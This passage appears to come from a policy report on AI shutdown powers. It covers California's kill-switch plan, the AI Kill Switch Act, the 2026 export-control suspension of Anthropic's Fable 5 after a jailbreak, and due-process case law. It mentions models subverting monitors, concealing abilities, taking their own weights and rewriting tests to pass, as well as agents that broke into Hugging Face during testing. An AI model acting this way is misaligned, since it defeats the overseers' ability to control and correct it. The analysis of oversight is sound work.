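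The amendments also create an AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises New York's banks and insurers. The department's examiners already know how to write findings and follow them up, which should help. Its powers over banks do not extend to AI developers, so the office cannot restrict a developer's growth or hold back a model. New York's Attorney General can ask a court to stop a business that breaks the law repeatedly, under a general statute that predates AI, but this would be slow and a single violation would not be enough.

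Illinois's SB 315 belongs to the same group of laws. Khan notes that OpenAI's proposed federal framework would write SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 into federal law and override state law. The framework lets developers decide whether to release a model, so OpenAI probably wouldn't want Congress to copy SB 315 if it let officials veto a release or stop a training run.

### Two stronger bills that did not survive

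California and New York both came close to stronger laws. SB 1047, which the California legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers to adopt safety protocols and build a shutdown capability before they started training, according to a later California State Assembly analysis. The bill would also have required a yearly independent audit and banned using or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to the official summary reproduced by LegiPlex, a legislative tracking service.

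The bill defined a full shutdown as stopping a model's training as well as its use. The Attorney General could have asked a court for an injunction to stop a company from training without the required safeguards, but no official could have ordered a shutdown directly. Seeking an injunction would have been slower than a mine inspector's order and much closer to a workplace inspector's recommendation to go to court.

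Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models for their size and cost rather than for how dangerous they were in use. Yet a year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold of 10^26 operations. His objection looks stronger now than it did in 2024, because some of the most capable models of 2026 took fewer operations than that to train.

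The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from deploying a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The Attorney General could have sought an injunction and penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Amendments later removed the ban and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million, and neither version applied to training.

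### California's plan for orders that bind

On 18 September 2026, after the summer's break-ins by AI agents, Newsom issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026). It gave the state's Government Operations Agency until 16 November to advise on four changes to the law: a "kill switch" for frontier models, independent checks on companies' safety documents, a wider definition of reportable incidents, and a requirement that large developers let verification organisations work on site. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, noted that the order revived parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed.

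The agency responded on 18 November with an 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises its proposals. The state would set baseline safety standards, and independent testers would check models throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would have to report more incidents. The state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to build better AI.

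The report recommends two kinds of order. A corrective order would require a developer to fix a problem, and the developer could contest it in court before it took effect. An emergency shutdown order would take effect immediately, and the developer could contest it in court afterwards.

This division is sound. The fictional developer's unmonitored agents call for a corrective order, because the company can connect its research tool to the monitor while lawyers argue about the details. If one of those agents started copying model weights to an outside server, even a fast court would be too slow. But the plan has a gap between these cases, because a company that disputed every corrective order could leave a fault in place for months if it was serious but not yet an emergency. A legislature could close most of that gap by giving the court a short deadline, or by making narrow orders, such as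 one that removes an agent's access to weights, binding during the appeal.

### The trigger for an emergency shutdown

The state would order a shutdown only if the developer could not or would not contain the danger itself. Johnson (2026), in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, says the power is for when companies refuse to act on systems that go wrong.

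Each company would first need a layered risk containment protocol, which independent reviewers would verify. For the fictional developer, one layer might cut off a single agent's access to the network. Another might suspend every agent using the same model, and the last would shut the model down for customers too. The state would then order the company to use a procedure that it had already written and that reviewers had seen working. Without one, an official would have to improvise and could easily shut down the wrong system.

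*Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a Bureau of AI article for corporate risk officers, objects that whoever holds emergency powers would have to judge under pressure what counts as an emergency. It recommends defining observable events in advance, such as a model acting outside its test environment.

The condition that the company has failed to act partly answers this objection. It is much easier for an official to show that a company was told to suspend a model at 14:00 and was still running it at 15:00 than to show that a catastrophe was likely. The condition works like the bank regulators' notice of deficiency.

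But a company will rarely refuse outright. It will probably report that its engineers are working on the problem, and that may well be true. The law therefore needs a deadline, which could be OpenAI's 30-minute limit for critical alarms, counted from the state's first call. The law should also state what the company must have achieved by then, so that opening an internal investigation would not count as containing the danger.

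The state also has to learn of a problem in time to act. SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline is too long for that, and the verifiers who might notice a problem sooner are not yet in place. SB 813, which Newsom signed in September, has the state certify independent verification organisations, but his executive order gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for applicants. California is unlikely to have certified verifiers working inside a developer before the second half of 2027, even if legislators make their presence compulsory.

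### Which official would decide

The governor's summary gives the shutdown authority to "the state". Legislators will have to choose who would hold it, and each of the obvious options has a drawback.

The Office of Emergency Services already receives incident reports and is staffed around the clock, but it knows much less about reinforcement learning than about fires and earthquakes. The Government Operations Agency will certify the verifiers and so may develop more expertise, but it is an administrative department with little experience of emergencies. The Attorney General's lawyers know how to defend an order and are used to preparing a case before acting.

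The governor could act fastest and would be accountable to voters, but may also have reasons to shut down a company, or to spare one, that have little to do with safety. Newsom is widely expected to run for president, and some of the companies concerned are among California's largest employers and taxpayers.

Splitting the decision would work better than giving it to any one of these alone. The director of emergency services could order the kind of 48-hour halt suggested for on-site inspectors, and the head of whichever agency supervised the verifiers could extend it.

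### A reserve power over automated research

The power to cap what the report calls recursive self-improvement reaches further into a company's research than any other part of the plan. The state would hold it in reserve and use it if automated research became too dangerous. In Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI praises the report for including a ban on recursive self-improvement. A ban would apply from the first day, but a reserve power has no effect until the state uses it. It could go unused for decades, as the pattern sanction for mines did for 32 years.

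The definition could weaken it further. The state describes recursive self-improvement as a model designing its own successor "without human input". No frontier developer works that way today, and a developer might avoid the definition by having an engineer approve each experiment. A cap on the computing power that agents use for research, like the one sketched for the fictional developer, would avoid this problem. Legislators should also specify which measurement would trigger the cap.

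### The outlook for January 2027

None of this is law yet. Wolffe (2026) reported on 1 December, in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*, that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations. Newsom did not name the lawmakers, but Senator Josh Becker has proposed a bill on the pace of AI development, and Senator Jerry McNerney has proposed one on safety standards and mandatory evaluations. Newsom planned to issue an executive order the following week so that agencies could begin the administrative work before the bills passed.

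He would prefer a special session, because laws passed in one can take effect much sooner. A bill passed in the ordinary 2027 session would normally take effect in January 2028. The new legislature meets on 7 December and Newsom leaves office in January, so the decision will probably fall to his successor, Xavier Becerra.

Becerra's position has hardened since the summer. In September, CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026) found that neither candidate for governor would commit to Newsom's requirements. In November, after winning, Becerra promised to move quickly to put "real shutdown authority" into law. He called the report a starting point, so he could still strengthen or weaken the powers. He has made no comparable promise about the cap on automated research, which developers will probably fight hardest.

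A proposed ballot initiative would go further than the report. According to the state's Legislative Analyst's Office, a commission would certify frontier companies every year. Companies would have to notify the commission before expanding their models' capabilities, and it could delay an expansion in limited circumstances and for a limited time. It could also issue emergency orders to address imminent catastrophic harm. The notice requirement is the useful part because it would let an official object before the work starts.

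### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed federal proposal for an emergency order is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in the U.S. House on 23 July 2026.

The bill covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power at market prices. On the assumptions used earlier for the fictional developer ($1.90 per chip-hour and 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second), that buys about 7.6 × 10^25 operations, a little below the threshold in SB 53. Because the limit is in dollars, halving the price of computing would double the size of the run needed to reach it. The bill applies only if the company also offers the technology to others and earns at least $500 million a year from it. A well-funded start-up that sold nothing would therefore not be covered, however capable its model,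 unless the Department of Homeland Security changed the definition in one of its yearly updates.

Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off users and shut the system down. When writing the detailed rules, the department would have to consider a graduated approach, which could include slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version.

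The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The Secretary would act through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency and consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Four kinds of event count, provided that they happen outside structured testing:

- Something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut down the system.
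- The system does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
- The system conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- There is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The bill's examples of a loss of control include a model that subverts its monitor, changes its own safety restrictions or obtains its own weights without permission.

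*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), an announcement from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, describes a power over systems that can cause catastrophic harm. The bill's text is narrower, because the power applies only after an incident has happened. This limit matters less than it seems to, since concealment and the theft of weights would usually come before any deaths.

A worse problem is that the definition, read literally, is far too broad, because models often pursue goals that nobody intended. A programming agent does this when it passes a test by rewriting the test, and the bill sets no minimum level of harm for this kind of incident. The Secretary's response must be proportionate, so a court would surely reject a shutdown over a rewritten test, but the Secretary could lawfully order some response on almost any day.

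The exemption for structured testing may also cover the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during internal tests. The bill defines red-teaming, one form of structured testing, as taking place in a controlled environment, and the government could argue that the environment stopped being controlled when the agents got out. OpenAI could reply that the exemption also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. Legislators could fix this with one sentence ending the exemption as soon as a system affects anything outside the test.

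### What happens after a federal order

Suppose the fictional developer's agents break into a hospital while working for a customer, and the Secretary orders the model shut down. The company must comply as soon as practicable. It must also preserve the weights and records, tell users how the order affects them and confirm that it has complied. The department then verifies this, if necessary by inspecting the company's premises, which is the only on-site inspection the bill expressly calls for.

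The company has until noon on Wednesday to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force while the request is pending. If the company asks on Wednesday, the Secretary has until the following Monday to decide. If the Secretary doesn't answer by the deadline, the request is refused, so the model would stay switched off even if the department were simply too busy to respond. The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order.

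The bill sets no standard of evidence for the Secretary's decision and no expiry date for an order. It also does not require the Secretary to lift an order once the company has fixed the fault. A company that missed the 48-hour window and lost in court would depend on the Secretary choosing to lift the order.

A developer that defied an order could face a fine of up to $20 million a day, after a hearing. For a developer with $50 billion in annual sales, that is about 15% of a day's revenue, so the fine alone might not be enough to secure compliance. But the department could also refer the matter to the Attorney General, who could ask a federal court to enforce the order, and few executives would defy a judge.

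The bill was not written with training in mind. An order to stop a model from running would halt reinforcement learning, which requires running the model, but it would not clearly halt pretraining. A company could argue that a half-trained model is not yet a system that can be shut down. The Secretary's power to order any proportionate action might extend to halting pretraining, but only a sympathetic court would accept that argument.

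TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the concern that businesses could build their operations around a model and then lose it without warning. The bill's provisions for earlier versions and backup systems address this well, provided that companies keep those versions ready and test them. The choice of department is harder to defend, because its cybersecurity agency understands intrusions, but the government's specialists in testing frontier models work at CAISI, part of the Commerce Department. Consulting the Secretary of Commerce helps only if CAISI's staff can answer within hours.

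PolicyRisk's bill tracker, *AI Kill Switch Act*, lists H.R. 9917 as still in committee. If the bill has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Other federal bills

The same deadline applies to the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) introduced in September 2025. It would set up a testing programme at the Department of Energy and bar developers from deploying an advanced system unless they took part. Developers would have to hand over code, weights and other material on request, and violators would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

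The bill's ban depends on whether a company has cooperated with the programme. Unlike a licensing scheme, it would not require a model to pass the tests, so a developer that handed over everything could still release a model with terrible results. A power to block such models might follow later, because the tests would give the government far better evidence than it has now and the bill would have the department draw up a plan for permanent oversight.

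The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published in June 2026, relies on private verifiers licensed by the government. Licensing gives the government power over verifiers, which could lose their business if they did careless work, but it gives no power over developers unless the law attaches a consequence to an unfavourable report. A verifier could therefore end up in METR's position at Anthropic.

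Senators have negotiated over a stronger draft. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

Two more proposals date from the autumn. The SAFE AI Act exists only as an outline, which Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) announced on 19 November. According to the Bureau of AI article, it includes an emergency power to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". The article also reports that a revised FRONTIER Act would create an Office of AI Security, penalise companies over near misses and guarantee verification organisations a place inside the developers. If the bill does this, it is the federal proposal closest to continuous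 on-site inspection.

The federal government has sometimes acted without waiting for legislation, as the suspension of two Claude models in June 2026 showed. But a statute written for the purpose makes it clearer when an agency can act and how the company can appeal.

### Whether Congress should override the states

The Trump administration has pressed for a single national AI policy and against state rules that it considers burdensome. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* traces this effort through an executive order in December 2025 and legislative recommendations in March 2026, and notes that states have kept passing AI laws. Several of the federal proposals would override state laws, which Congress can do but an executive order cannot.

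Supporters of federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, have a good argument about shutdowns. If California switched off a widely used model, a hospital in Ohio would lose it too, and Ohio voters have no say over California's governor. The federal government also has classified information about cyberattacks and foreign developers that a state agency would not see. Without preemption, developers might also face several sets of tests and reporting deadlines for the same model.

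The main reply is that Congress might remove the state powers without replacing them. OpenAI's framework would do this, because CAISI could only make recommendations. If Congress passed it after California had enacted a shutdown power, nobody in the United States would hold that power under either law. California also has an unusually strong claim to act, because 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are there, according to Newsom's executive order.

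Jacobs and her colleagues propose a compromise in which federal law sets a minimum and states may go further. Critics object that companies would then receive conflicting orders, but this would rarely be a problem for shutdowns. If the Secretary of Homeland Security told a company to slow a model and California told it to switch the model off, the company could obey both by switching it off. The orders would conflict only if a federal agency required the model to keep running, for example for military use. In that case, the law could give the federal order priority.

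H.R. 9917 has no clause overriding state safety laws, though it would exempt what companies submit to the department from state public-records laws. Leaving the state safety laws in place for now seems right, because Congress would have a much better case for displacing California's emergency power once a federal agency had an equivalent power and enough staff to use it at night and on weekends.

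### The powers compared

| Law or proposal | Trigger | Who decides | When it takes effect | Court review | Reach over training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | Breach of the law or of the company's own framework | A court, if the Attorney General sues | After judgment | The penalty requires a lawsuit | None; large developers report on risks from internal use |
| RAISE, as amended (from January 2027) | Breach of the law | A court, if the Attorney General sues | After judgment | The penalty requires a lawsuit | None |
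| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Missing safeguards, or use or release at unreasonable risk | A court, if the Attorney General sues | When the court orders it | Before any injunction | Yes, for training without the required safeguards |
| California report: corrective order | A problem the developer must fix | A state official, not yet chosen | After the developer has had the chance to contest it | Before the order binds | Possible, since the state's standards would cover training |
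| California report: emergency shutdown | A danger the developer cannot or will not contain | A state official, not yet chosen | At once | Afterwards | Depends on the statute; a separate reserve power would cap automated research |
| AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917 (in committee) | A covered incident, including a loss of control outside testing | The Secretary of Homeland Security | As soon as practicable after the order | Petition to the appeals court within 60 days | Reinforcement learning, probably; pretraining is doubtful |
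| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (not passed) | Deployment without taking part in federal testing | Congress, through a ban in the statute | From the moment of deployment | When the company contests a penalty | None directly |

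## The June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the US government used export control law to make Anthropic restrict its two newest models three days after their release. The company switched both off worldwide, and the public version, Fable 5, stayed off for almost three weeks. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, this was the first government intervention to suspend general access to a model. The directive was a summary order because it took effect before Anthropic had a hearing. Congress had passed no law for stopping a dangerous AI model, so officials relied on one written to control what American companies send abroad.

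### From release to shutdown

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had strong safeguards. These included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests resembling hacking attempts. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners for defending computer systems.

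Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon has invested billions in Anthropic and supplies some of its chips. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told senior officials about the research, according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*. An administration official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the government tried to get Anthropic to pause the release and sent its letter only after that failed.

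| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June | At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic receives a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barring foreign nationals from the models without a licence. It turns both off for everyone that night. |
| 18 June | Four members of the House of Representatives ask Lutnick to explain the order |
| 23 June | A customer, Legion LegalTech, sues the government |
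| 26 June | Lutnick lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | Lutnick withdraws the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5 |

The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including those who worked for Anthropic. Gizmodo reported that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in that time, so Americans lost access too.

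### An export licence requirement as a stop order

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company, usually in private, that it needs a licence for a particular export. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented.

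Anthropic could in theory have applied for a licence to keep its foreign customers, but the rule Lutnick cited, 15 CFR 744.22, requires officials to review applications with a presumption of denial. The licence requirement was therefore effectively a ban for a company with users in most countries.

The order looks like this when divided into the seven parts of a power:

| Part | The June order |
|---|---|
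| Trigger | An "unacceptable risk" that the models would serve military intelligence in certain countries, such as China or Russia |
| Evidence required | The rule sets no standard, and Lutnick's letter did not explain the risk |
| Who decides | The Commerce Secretary, without needing other departments to agree |
| When it takes effect | At once |
| How long it lasts | "Until further notice" |
| How it ends | Commerce withdraws it, with no published test for doing so |
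| Who reviews it | Courts, to a very limited extent; the order stays in force unless a judge blocks it |

Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) quoted the phrase "until further notice" from the letter.

The four House members, two from each party, asked about most of these parts in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026): what evidence Commerce had, whether it had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem, what would end the restriction and who would decide. One of them, Ted Lieu, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act five weeks later. Like the restriction, his bill lacks a standard of evidence and an expiry date.

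### Why no hearing came first

The Administrative Procedure Act normally makes federal agencies consult the public before they issue rules, sets procedures for formal hearings and lets people challenge agency decisions in court. Congress exempted export controls from all three in 50 U.S.C. 4821. The government has a good reason to restrict exports of chips without warning, because a company that knew about a ban in advance could ship them first. That reason is weaker for a model that stays on the company's servers, because foreign users with a few days' notice could not take the model with them, although they could use it for an attack in the meantime.

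According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that Commerce can send an "is informed" letter without formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications.

Lutnick also cited a provision that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. This was riskier, because the controls apply to technologies that the government has identified through a process that must include a public comment period. The House members asked whether Commerce had followed that process and, if not, what allowed the department to skip it.

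### What a court could have done

In *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State*, a case about computer files for 3D-printed guns, the federal appeals court that covers California held that courts effectively cannot review Commerce's decisions under the 2018 export control act. A company can still argue that Commerce acted entirely outside the powers Congress gave it, but this argument succeeds only if the agency has plainly broken a clear limit in the statute. A Chinese textile company tried it in the D.C. Circuit case *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022) and failed to get an injunction.

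A developer could also bring constitutional claims. In *Anthropic v. Department of War* (2026), a separate dispute over the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and denied it due process.

Anthropic complied with the June order and negotiated, so the first lawsuit came from a customer. Legion, an American company that makes tools for lawyers, has software developers in Canada. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reported that Legion called the damage "immediate, irreparable and existential" in its court filing. The government withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, so the company's request for an injunction lost most of its urgency.

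Legion argued that the government had exceeded its authority under the export control act. That argument depends largely on whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. When a user in Toronto sends a question to Anthropic's servers and gets an answer, the model's weights never leave the United States. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treated remote use of software as outside export controls. In January 2026, the House passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

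The government had two replies. Access to a model can transfer some of its technology, because foreign companies can train their own models on large numbers of its answers, a technique called distillation. An answer that helped someone build a cyberweapon might also count as controlled technology. Rozenshtein made that argument in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) and found the order's legal basis at least plausible, but he wrote the day before the letter became public. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter restricted the models themselves, not particular answers, and that BIS has said the mere possibility of access to a technology is not a release of it.

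The letter also went far beyond the risk named in the rule, which concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries. The order applied to foreign nationals from every country, including Canada and Britain. The government would probably have had the weaker argument in a court that could examine the question fully. But with review this narrow, a legally doubtful order could easily have lasted for months.

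### How dangerous the jailbreak was

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest version of the government's case. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said the jailbreak could make a cyberweapon work, the warning came from a partner both sides trusted, and Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Kessler later told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk.

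An export lawyer in Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* finds the government's case persuasive, because officials who fear a dangerous export can stop it first and settle the technical questions later. That makes sense if waiting could be disastrous and a mistaken order would cause relatively little disruption. But this order caused a lot of disruption, because it withdrew a product that Anthropic had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

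Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, complained that the government had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The company wrote that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Its later tests supported this, since every model it tried, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. If those results are right, switching off Fable 5 did very little to hinder attackers.

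Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but outside cybersecurity experts made a similar point in an open letter. Anthropic reported that researchers at CAISI, the government's AI testing body, had tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. That is awkward for the government, because Kessler had named CAISI when a member of Congress asked who assesses the risks.

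Anthropic did not respond in its statement to the complaint that it had refused an earlier request. If officials had shown the company a real flaw and it had declined to act, they would have had a much better reason to issue a binding order, though not necessarily one this broad.

Nationality was also a strange way to divide safe users from dangerous ones. The order did not bar an American criminal from using the jailbreak, but it did bar a Canadian researcher at Anthropic from using the model to help fix it. The order kept the jailbreak from American criminals only because Anthropic could not tell which users were American.

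Anthropic wrote that officials should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Amodei had proposed such a power two days before the letter arrived.

### How the order ended

After two weeks of daily talks, Lutnick allowed more than 100 US companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5 again. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could use it too. Mythos 5 was released first even though it had fewer safeguards than Fable 5. The government knew exactly who would be using Mythos 5, while Fable 5 was open to anyone.

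Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Blocked requests to Fable 5 go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often, so Fable 5 was somewhat less useful to programmers when it returned.

The company made four broader commitments to the government:

- It will give officials early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and let them test the safeguards before a broad release.
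- It will quickly investigate serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse and tell the government about them.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will help develop a shared, voluntary security standard for the industry.

Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, describes the commitments as made in exchange for lifting the controls. They resemble the promises in a bank's consent order, but Anthropic's account includes no deadlines or tests for whether the company has kept them. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had satisfied officials. Another developer in the same position would therefore have to guess what to fix.

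Both sides wanted to settle. Anthropic was preparing to go public, and Bove (2026) points out in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that open hostility with the administration could have disrupted those plans. The government had reason to worry that a long ban would damage confidence in the American AI industry. The end of the order is therefore poor evidence of how serious the original danger was. Officials might have lifted it because the new classifier worked, because the jailbreak had never been very serious, or because they had got the cooperation they wanted.

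In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick reserved the right to change the licence requirements if circumstances changed, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners that same day, at the government's request. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary system under which developers can give the government access to models up to 30 days before release. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not take part, so a company might reasonably see participation as less than fully voluntary.

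### Nothing between a request and a ban

The administration says it began with a mild measure, a request to pause the release. When that failed, it had no set of gradually stronger powers to use, and its first binding measure was one of the most severe available. Just Security suggests that without broader AI safety rules, Commerce may have no choice but to send private, one-off directives.

An agency with more options could have sent Anthropic the Amazon report with a written finding and given it 24 hours to respond. If the response was poor, the agency could have ordered Anthropic to send every cybersecurity request to Opus 4.8 until it had a better classifier. Students and accountants could have kept using Fable 5 in the meantime. Anthropic eventually adopted a narrower version of this restriction. The partial measure might have failed if users could disguise their requests to get past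 the classifiers, and a full suspension would then have been much easier to defend.

Anthropic withdrew the models worldwide within hours, but the shutdown did not test a training halt. Anthropic kept the weights, and its American staff could still use the models internally and train their successors. Export law might affect training indirectly. Rozenshtein considers the weights the clearest example of a technology that export law can control, and a rule about them would apply to employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents. Barring those employees from the weights could badly disrupt a training run, but everyone else could continue it.

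The case also did not involve an on-site inspector. The warning came from researchers at Amazon, and METR's staff did not start work inside Anthropic until the autumn. An inspector could have run Amazon's prompts on Fable 5 and several older models that Friday and told federal officials whether the new model could do anything the older ones could not. CAISI could have made the same comparison without an office at Anthropic, so the episode is a better argument for testing a claim before acting on it than for stationing officials at the company.

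## When the government may act before a hearing

Export control law let officials suspend Fable 5 in June without a hearing, but no statute can override the Constitution. The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to deprive anyone of "life, liberty, or property, without due process of law", and the Fourteenth Amendment applies the same rule to the states. Companies can rely on both amendments. Property here includes more than land and goods, and courts have protected a horse trainer's licence and a bank president's job. A frontier developer has rights in its chips and model weights, so an order to stop using them would almost certainly count as depriving it of property.

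Due process normally requires a hearing before the government imposes a loss. The hearing can be a full trial with witnesses or just a chance to answer in writing. If the danger is urgent, the government may act first and hear the owner afterwards. The Supreme Court developed this exception over 80 years, in disputes about poultry, a savings association, vitamins, racehorses, coal and a small-town bank.

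### Three early cases: poultry, a savings association and vitamins

In October 1906, Chicago food inspectors demanded that a cold-storage warehouse hand over 47 barrels of poultry they believed had gone bad. A city ordinance required them to seize and destroy such food at once. The company refused, so the inspectors shut down the whole warehouse, which usually held about $2 million of goods. In *North American Cold Storage Company v. City of Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court upheld the ordinance because bad food could kill people and the owner could sue the inspectors afterwards. In that suit, the inspectors would have to convince a jury that the food had been unfit to eat.

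The company argued that there was no emergency, because the poultry would keep for three months in the freezer. The justices replied that somebody would have to guard it until then, and might fail, and that legislators could decide whether to require a hearing first. A court might give the same answer to a developer that offered to lock up a dangerous model until a hearing. But the Court also called the closure of the whole warehouse "arbitrary and wholly indefensible". The company's lawyer had not pressed that complaint, so the remark does not bind later courts, but it is still a good warning against stopping all of a developer's work because of one model.

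The ruling depended on the owner's right to sue afterwards, but a developer today could rarely bring such a suit. Federal law protects officials from most claims for damages, and it also protects the government when the official was exercising discretion. A statute on AI orders would need to give companies another remedy.

In 1946, federal regulators took over the Long Beach Federal Savings and Loan Association without notice and put a conservator in charge. Their accusations included that managers had falsified records and that a director had removed a $50,000 cheque while examiners were at work. In *Fahey v. Mallonee* (1947), the Supreme Court called the takeover drastic but allowed it. The Court reasoned that a lender's credit would not survive a public investigation and that bank supervisors had almost always acted this way.

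The statute in *Fahey* set almost no standards for a takeover. The justices accepted the regulators' own rules instead, because those rules listed the usual grounds in banking law. An AI agency would have no such tradition to rely on, so Congress should write the grounds into the AI statute.

The Court also held that the association could not accept a federal charter and then challenge its conditions. Under a licensing scheme like the one Wills proposes, the same reasoning would make it harder for a developer to challenge an emergency halt that its licence allowed. The holding might not be decisive, because courts have since become warier of governments that require applicants to give up constitutional rights in exchange for a permit.

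The third case involved a harmless product, Nutrilite, a food supplement made of alfalfa, watercress, parsley and synthetic vitamins. Its salesmen carried a booklet suggesting that it relieved diabetes and many other ailments. Between September and December 1948, the government seized shipments eleven times because it considered the booklet misleading. In *Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry* (1950), the U.S. Supreme Court held that when only property is at stake, the owner need only get a hearing "at some stage". Each Nutrilite seizure began a court case in which the company could defend itself. The Attorney General also had to agree to each case, so the food and drug officials could not act alone.

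Justice Robert Jackson dissented. The trial judges had found that the government brought cases all over the country to harass the company and hurt its business before anyone could hear its defence. Jackson thought the majority had ignored this finding. A developer that believed officials were punishing it would begin its argument with his dissent.

### The Mathews test and a suspended horse trainer

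In 1970, the Court required a full hearing before officials cut off welfare payments, because the recipients might have nothing else to live on. Six years later it had to decide whether the same was true of disability benefits. George Eldridge had received them for anxiety and a bad back. Officials read his medical reports, told him they planned to stop the payments and let him reply in writing. He wanted to appear in person first. The Court used his case, *Mathews v. Eldridge*, to set out three factors that judges still weigh:

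1. The private interest that the government's action affects.
2. The risk of a mistaken loss under the existing procedures, and how much extra safeguards would probably reduce it.
3. The government's interest, including the cost and burden of those extra safeguards.

The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Eldridge, partly because he would receive every missed payment if he later proved his case. Doctors' reports were also easier to assess on paper than the disputed stories in many welfare cases, and extra hearings would use money that could go to other claimants. Eldridge's supporters pointed out that officials often reversed decisions to stop benefits, but the reversal rate ranged from 3.3% to 58.6% depending on how one counted, and the Court did not treat it as decisive.

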